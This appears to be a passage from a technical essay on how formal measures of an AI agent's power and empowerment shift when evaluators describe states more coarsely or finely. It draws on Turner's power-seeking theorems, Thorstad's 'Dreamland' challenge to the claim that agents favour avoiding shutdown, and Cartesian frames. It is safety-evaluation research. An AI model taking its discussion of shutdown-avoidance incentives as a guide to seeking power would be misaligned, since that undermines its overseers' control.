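The first equality holds because Z adds nothing once O is known. The final step holds because information is never negative. The inequality holds for every way of choosing actions, including the one that is best for Z, so the maximum for Z can't exceed the maximum for O.

The inequality compares one position under two descriptions, so it doesn't guarantee that two positions keep their ranking when the description changes. Merging the archive's nine labels raises neither option's empowerment, but it lowers the archive's enough to put the folder ahead.

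An agent at state y has at least as much empowerment as an agent at state x, under every description of the outcomes, if it can imitate everything the agent at x can do. For each action at x, there must be an action at y, or a random mixture of actions, with the same distribution of outcomes. The distributions then also match when outcomes are grouped more coarsely. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes, and Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) note in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that randomising a channel's input never raises its capacity, so the agent at x cannot have more empowerment than the agent at y.

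The coarser reading must also be derived from the finer one. Shah and colleagues use a sensor that selects parts of the state, then add noise to its reading. Suppose a sensor for the full state measures the agent's effect at a strength of 3 against noise of 1, which gives 1 bit. A sensor for only one part might amplify that effect to 15 before the same noise is added, which gives 2 bits even though the sensor covers less of the state.

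Merging starting states is a separate operation that can't raise the average of maximum empowerment but can raise effective empowerment. Salge and colleagues credit the first result to a 2010 work by Capdepuy. To see the second, suppose a program archives every report marked "final" and sends every draft to the folder. If the evaluator takes the mark into account, the program's action is certain, so its effective empowerment is 0. If half the reports are final and the evaluator ignores the mark, the action appears to vary freely and carries 1 bit of information about where the report goes.

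Less information also does not always mean less attainable reward. In an example adapted from Rauh and colleagues, a server is in condition A, B or C with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. A warning light is always red in A, always green in C, and green two times out of three in B. An agent that sees only the light earns 1 for pressing left in B or right in C, and 0 otherwise. Its best average reward is 0.375.

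Suppose the evaluator merges A and B when modelling the light, giving both a 1/3 chance of green. The modelled light carries less information about the server, but the best average reward rises to 0.5. Averaging moves half of B's green readings to A, where no button earns anything, so the agent less often confuses B with C when the light is green. An evaluator using this model would overstate what the agent can earn.

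### Rewards that ignore the extra detail

Refining the state description doesn't change the attainable values if rewards depend only on the coarse state. A policy produces the same sequence of coarse states whether or not the evaluator records more detail, so its rewards are the same. The best total over all policies is therefore also unchanged.

This proof assumes that the coarse model predicts transitions correctly, which the model with the merged "deleted" state did not. It also assumes that the set of policies stays the same. If the agent can see the new detail, the best total can rise, as it did from 0.9 to 1 for the agent that learned which room it was in. Finally, the proof assumes that the new states don't get separate random rewards. When the nine labels got them, the archive's POWER rose above the folder's.

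The choice of reward distribution matters even when everyone accepts the same states. In a three-outcome version of one of Tarsney's examples, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other two is certain to avoid the bad one from the first position, but has only an 80% chance of avoiding it from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 50% chance of getting it from the first position and a 60% chance from the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions predicts which one an agent is more likely to choose under every reward distribution that treats outcomes symmetrically.

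### What the "more options" theorem needs

Turner and colleagues prove that a state with "more options" than another has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. An option here is a record of how much time a policy spends in each state. The theorem requires the first state's options to contain a copy of the second's, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns all the second state's options into options of the first. Options that are never strictly best for any reward function don't need a copy.

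With γ close to 1, only the long-run options matter. In the six-state description, the archive has one long-run option, staying archived, and the folder has three, one for each team. Swapping the archive with the first team turns the archive's option into one of the folder's.

The proof uses the same swap. Whenever the archive is better, its reward exceeds all three teams' rewards, so exchanging its reward with the first team's makes the folder better. Different assignments of rewards remain different after the exchange, so the folder is better under at least as many assignments as the archive is. Six different rewards can be assigned to the six states in 720 ways. The folder is better in 540 of them and the archive in 180.

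Counting options isn't enough to support this result, because a position with more options can have less POWER. Suppose one position lets the agent choose between two teams with certainty. Another offers three buttons, each of which picks at random between a different pair from three other teams. The second position has more options, but neither position contains a copy of the other. With independent uniform rewards, the first has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has 5/8.

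A refinement preserves the copy if it splits the swapped states in the same way. Suppose a report can be compressed or uncompressed wherever it ends up, and the agent can always switch between the two. The archive now has two final states and the folder leads to six. Each archive state can be swapped with the matching state of the first team, so the folder still has more POWER, 6/7 against 2/3. Splitting states that are in neither the smaller set of options nor its copy also preserves the copy.

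Splitting only the archive state can destroy the copy, even if the agent doesn't control the split. If the system assigns one of nine labels at random, the folder still has more POWER under independent uniform rewards. But the comparison changes for reward functions that give 1 to one state and 0 to all the others. With one archive state, archiving is better under one of these functions and the folder is better under three. With nine archive states, the function that rewards a given label gives archiving an average of 1/9 and the folder 0, so archiving is better under nine functions while the folder is still better under only three.

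*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses a similar split to challenge the theorem's best-known application, the claim that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it. Accepting this result implies that there is an easy way to keep agents harmless. One could object that a sophisticated agent would value all these states alike, but that objection abandons the counting method that made shutdown look unattractive.

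Turner accepted the first alternative for Pac-Man, provided the extra states exist in the agent's interface. Under the second alternative, the proof is still valid but has limited use, because we can no longer assume that any state's reward can be exchanged with any other's. Later extensions keep that assumption. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers many ways of choosing besides optimal policies, and *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies the argument to training. The 2023 paper still assigns one reward to each listed state and considers every way of rearranging those rewards.

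The theorem also concerns what the best policy could do. Turner and colleagues describe one position with three final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among 10^(10^10), and another with two final states that are easy to find. The first position has more POWER, but an agent that learns by trying actions at random has more practical control in the second.

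### One agent, several world models

Other people's choices complicate these comparisons, because what the agent brings about also depends on what they do. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) offers a way to describe one agent under several models of the world. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each option the agent has and a column for each way the environment might be. The cell in row a and column e contains the resulting possible world, written a·e, which can be a whole history.

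*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses these tables to define what an agent can do and know. Let S be a set of worlds, such as all worlds where the agent carries an umbrella.

- The agent can *ensure* S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can *prevent* S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It can *observe* S if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, some row a gives the same result as a₀ whenever a's result is in S, and the same result as a₁ whenever it isn't.

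An agent that chooses whether to carry an umbrella without seeing the weather can ensure or prevent carrying one. It can't observe rain, because it has no option of carrying the umbrella only if it rains. If it can look outside first, it gains that option and the option of carrying the umbrella only if it doesn't rain, and it can then observe rain.

To make the model coarser, the evaluator applies a function p that replaces each detailed world with a coarser one. If a row lies entirely inside S, its coarser version lies entirely inside p(S), so an agent that can ensure S can also ensure p(S). But an agent that can prevent S can't always prevent p(S). For example, an agent that must archive a report but can choose its label can prevent "archived as final". If the evaluator ignores labels, this outcome becomes "archived", which the agent can't prevent. The ability to prevent S does carry over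 if, whenever p merges several worlds, S contains all of them or none.

Comparisons between two agents also survive. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* treats a second agent as at least as strong as a first if a function g turns each option a of the first agent into an option of the second, and a function h turns each environment f of the second into an environment of the first, so that a·h(f) = g(a)·f. The second agent can then ensure everything the first can. Applying p to both sides of the equation keeps them equal, so g and h also work in the coarser model. This extends the inclusion argument to cases where other people affect the result.

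*Functors and Coarse Worlds* shows with an example that observing behaves differently. An AI receives a number and must say whether it is prime, and working out the answer heats the machine.

| Option | Number is prime | Number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Work it out and answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| Work it out and answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| Answer "prime" without thinking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
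| Answer "not prime" without thinking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| Waste energy and answer "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Waste energy and answer "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

If the model ignores heat, the AI can observe whether the number is prime. For instance, it can work out the answer, then say "prime" for primes and "not prime" for other numbers. If the model includes heat, combining the same two answers, each given without thinking, would require a row that is right and cool in both columns. No such row exists, so the AI can't observe primality in the finer model, although neither the machine nor its abilities have changed.

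A log of database lookups has the same effect. Suppose an agent can check for a backup before deciding whether to delete a file. If the model includes only the files, the agent can observe whether a backup exists. If the model also includes the log, no option that involves checking exactly matches "delete without checking", because checking leaves an entry. The agent can then no longer observe the backup in this formal sense, even though it can still look. Removing detail from a model preserves whatever the agent can observe, as long as the coarser model still distinguishes the property in question.

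Frames contain no probabilities, so they can show whether an agent can do something but can't give a graded score. Adding one column, which represents another possible environment, can change the result. For example, if a meteor might strike before the agent exists, the agent can no longer ensure that it carries an umbrella, however unlikely the meteor is.

### What to report with a score

Each of these results depends on conditions that a bare score doesn't reveal. An evaluator should therefore publish five things with it:

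- **The state description.** The evaluator should list which differences count, and say whether merging came before or after computing reachability.
- **Whose recovery options count.** An inclusion that holds for the operator's commands may fail for the agent's.
- **The interface.** This covers the available commands, the replies, the length of a step and the number of steps. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment keeps alternating between odd and even numbers of steps.
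- **The reward distribution.** For measures without rewards, the evaluator should give the weights on states instead. Readers also need to know whether states that differ only in detail can have different rewards.
- **Results under at least one finer and one coarser description.** These can expose a fragile ranking, although agreement among three descriptions doesn't prove that a ranking is robust.

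For the archived report, such an entry could specify that states include only the report's location, that only the agent's own commands count, and that the agent sees the location but not the label. Rewards are independent and uniform for each state, with γ close to 1. The folder then has more POWER than the archive, 3/4 against 1/2. If the nine labels count as separate states with separate rewards, the archive has more, 9/10 against 3/4. If the three teams count as one destination, both have 1/2. The folder's lead therefore depends on ignoring the labels and counting the teams separately.

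The finer description should split the two options unequally, as the labels do. Recording whether each report is compressed would have left the folder ahead and made the ranking look more robust than it is. If one position offers every outcome the other does, the evaluator should report that too, because no coarser description of the outcomes can then reverse the ranking.
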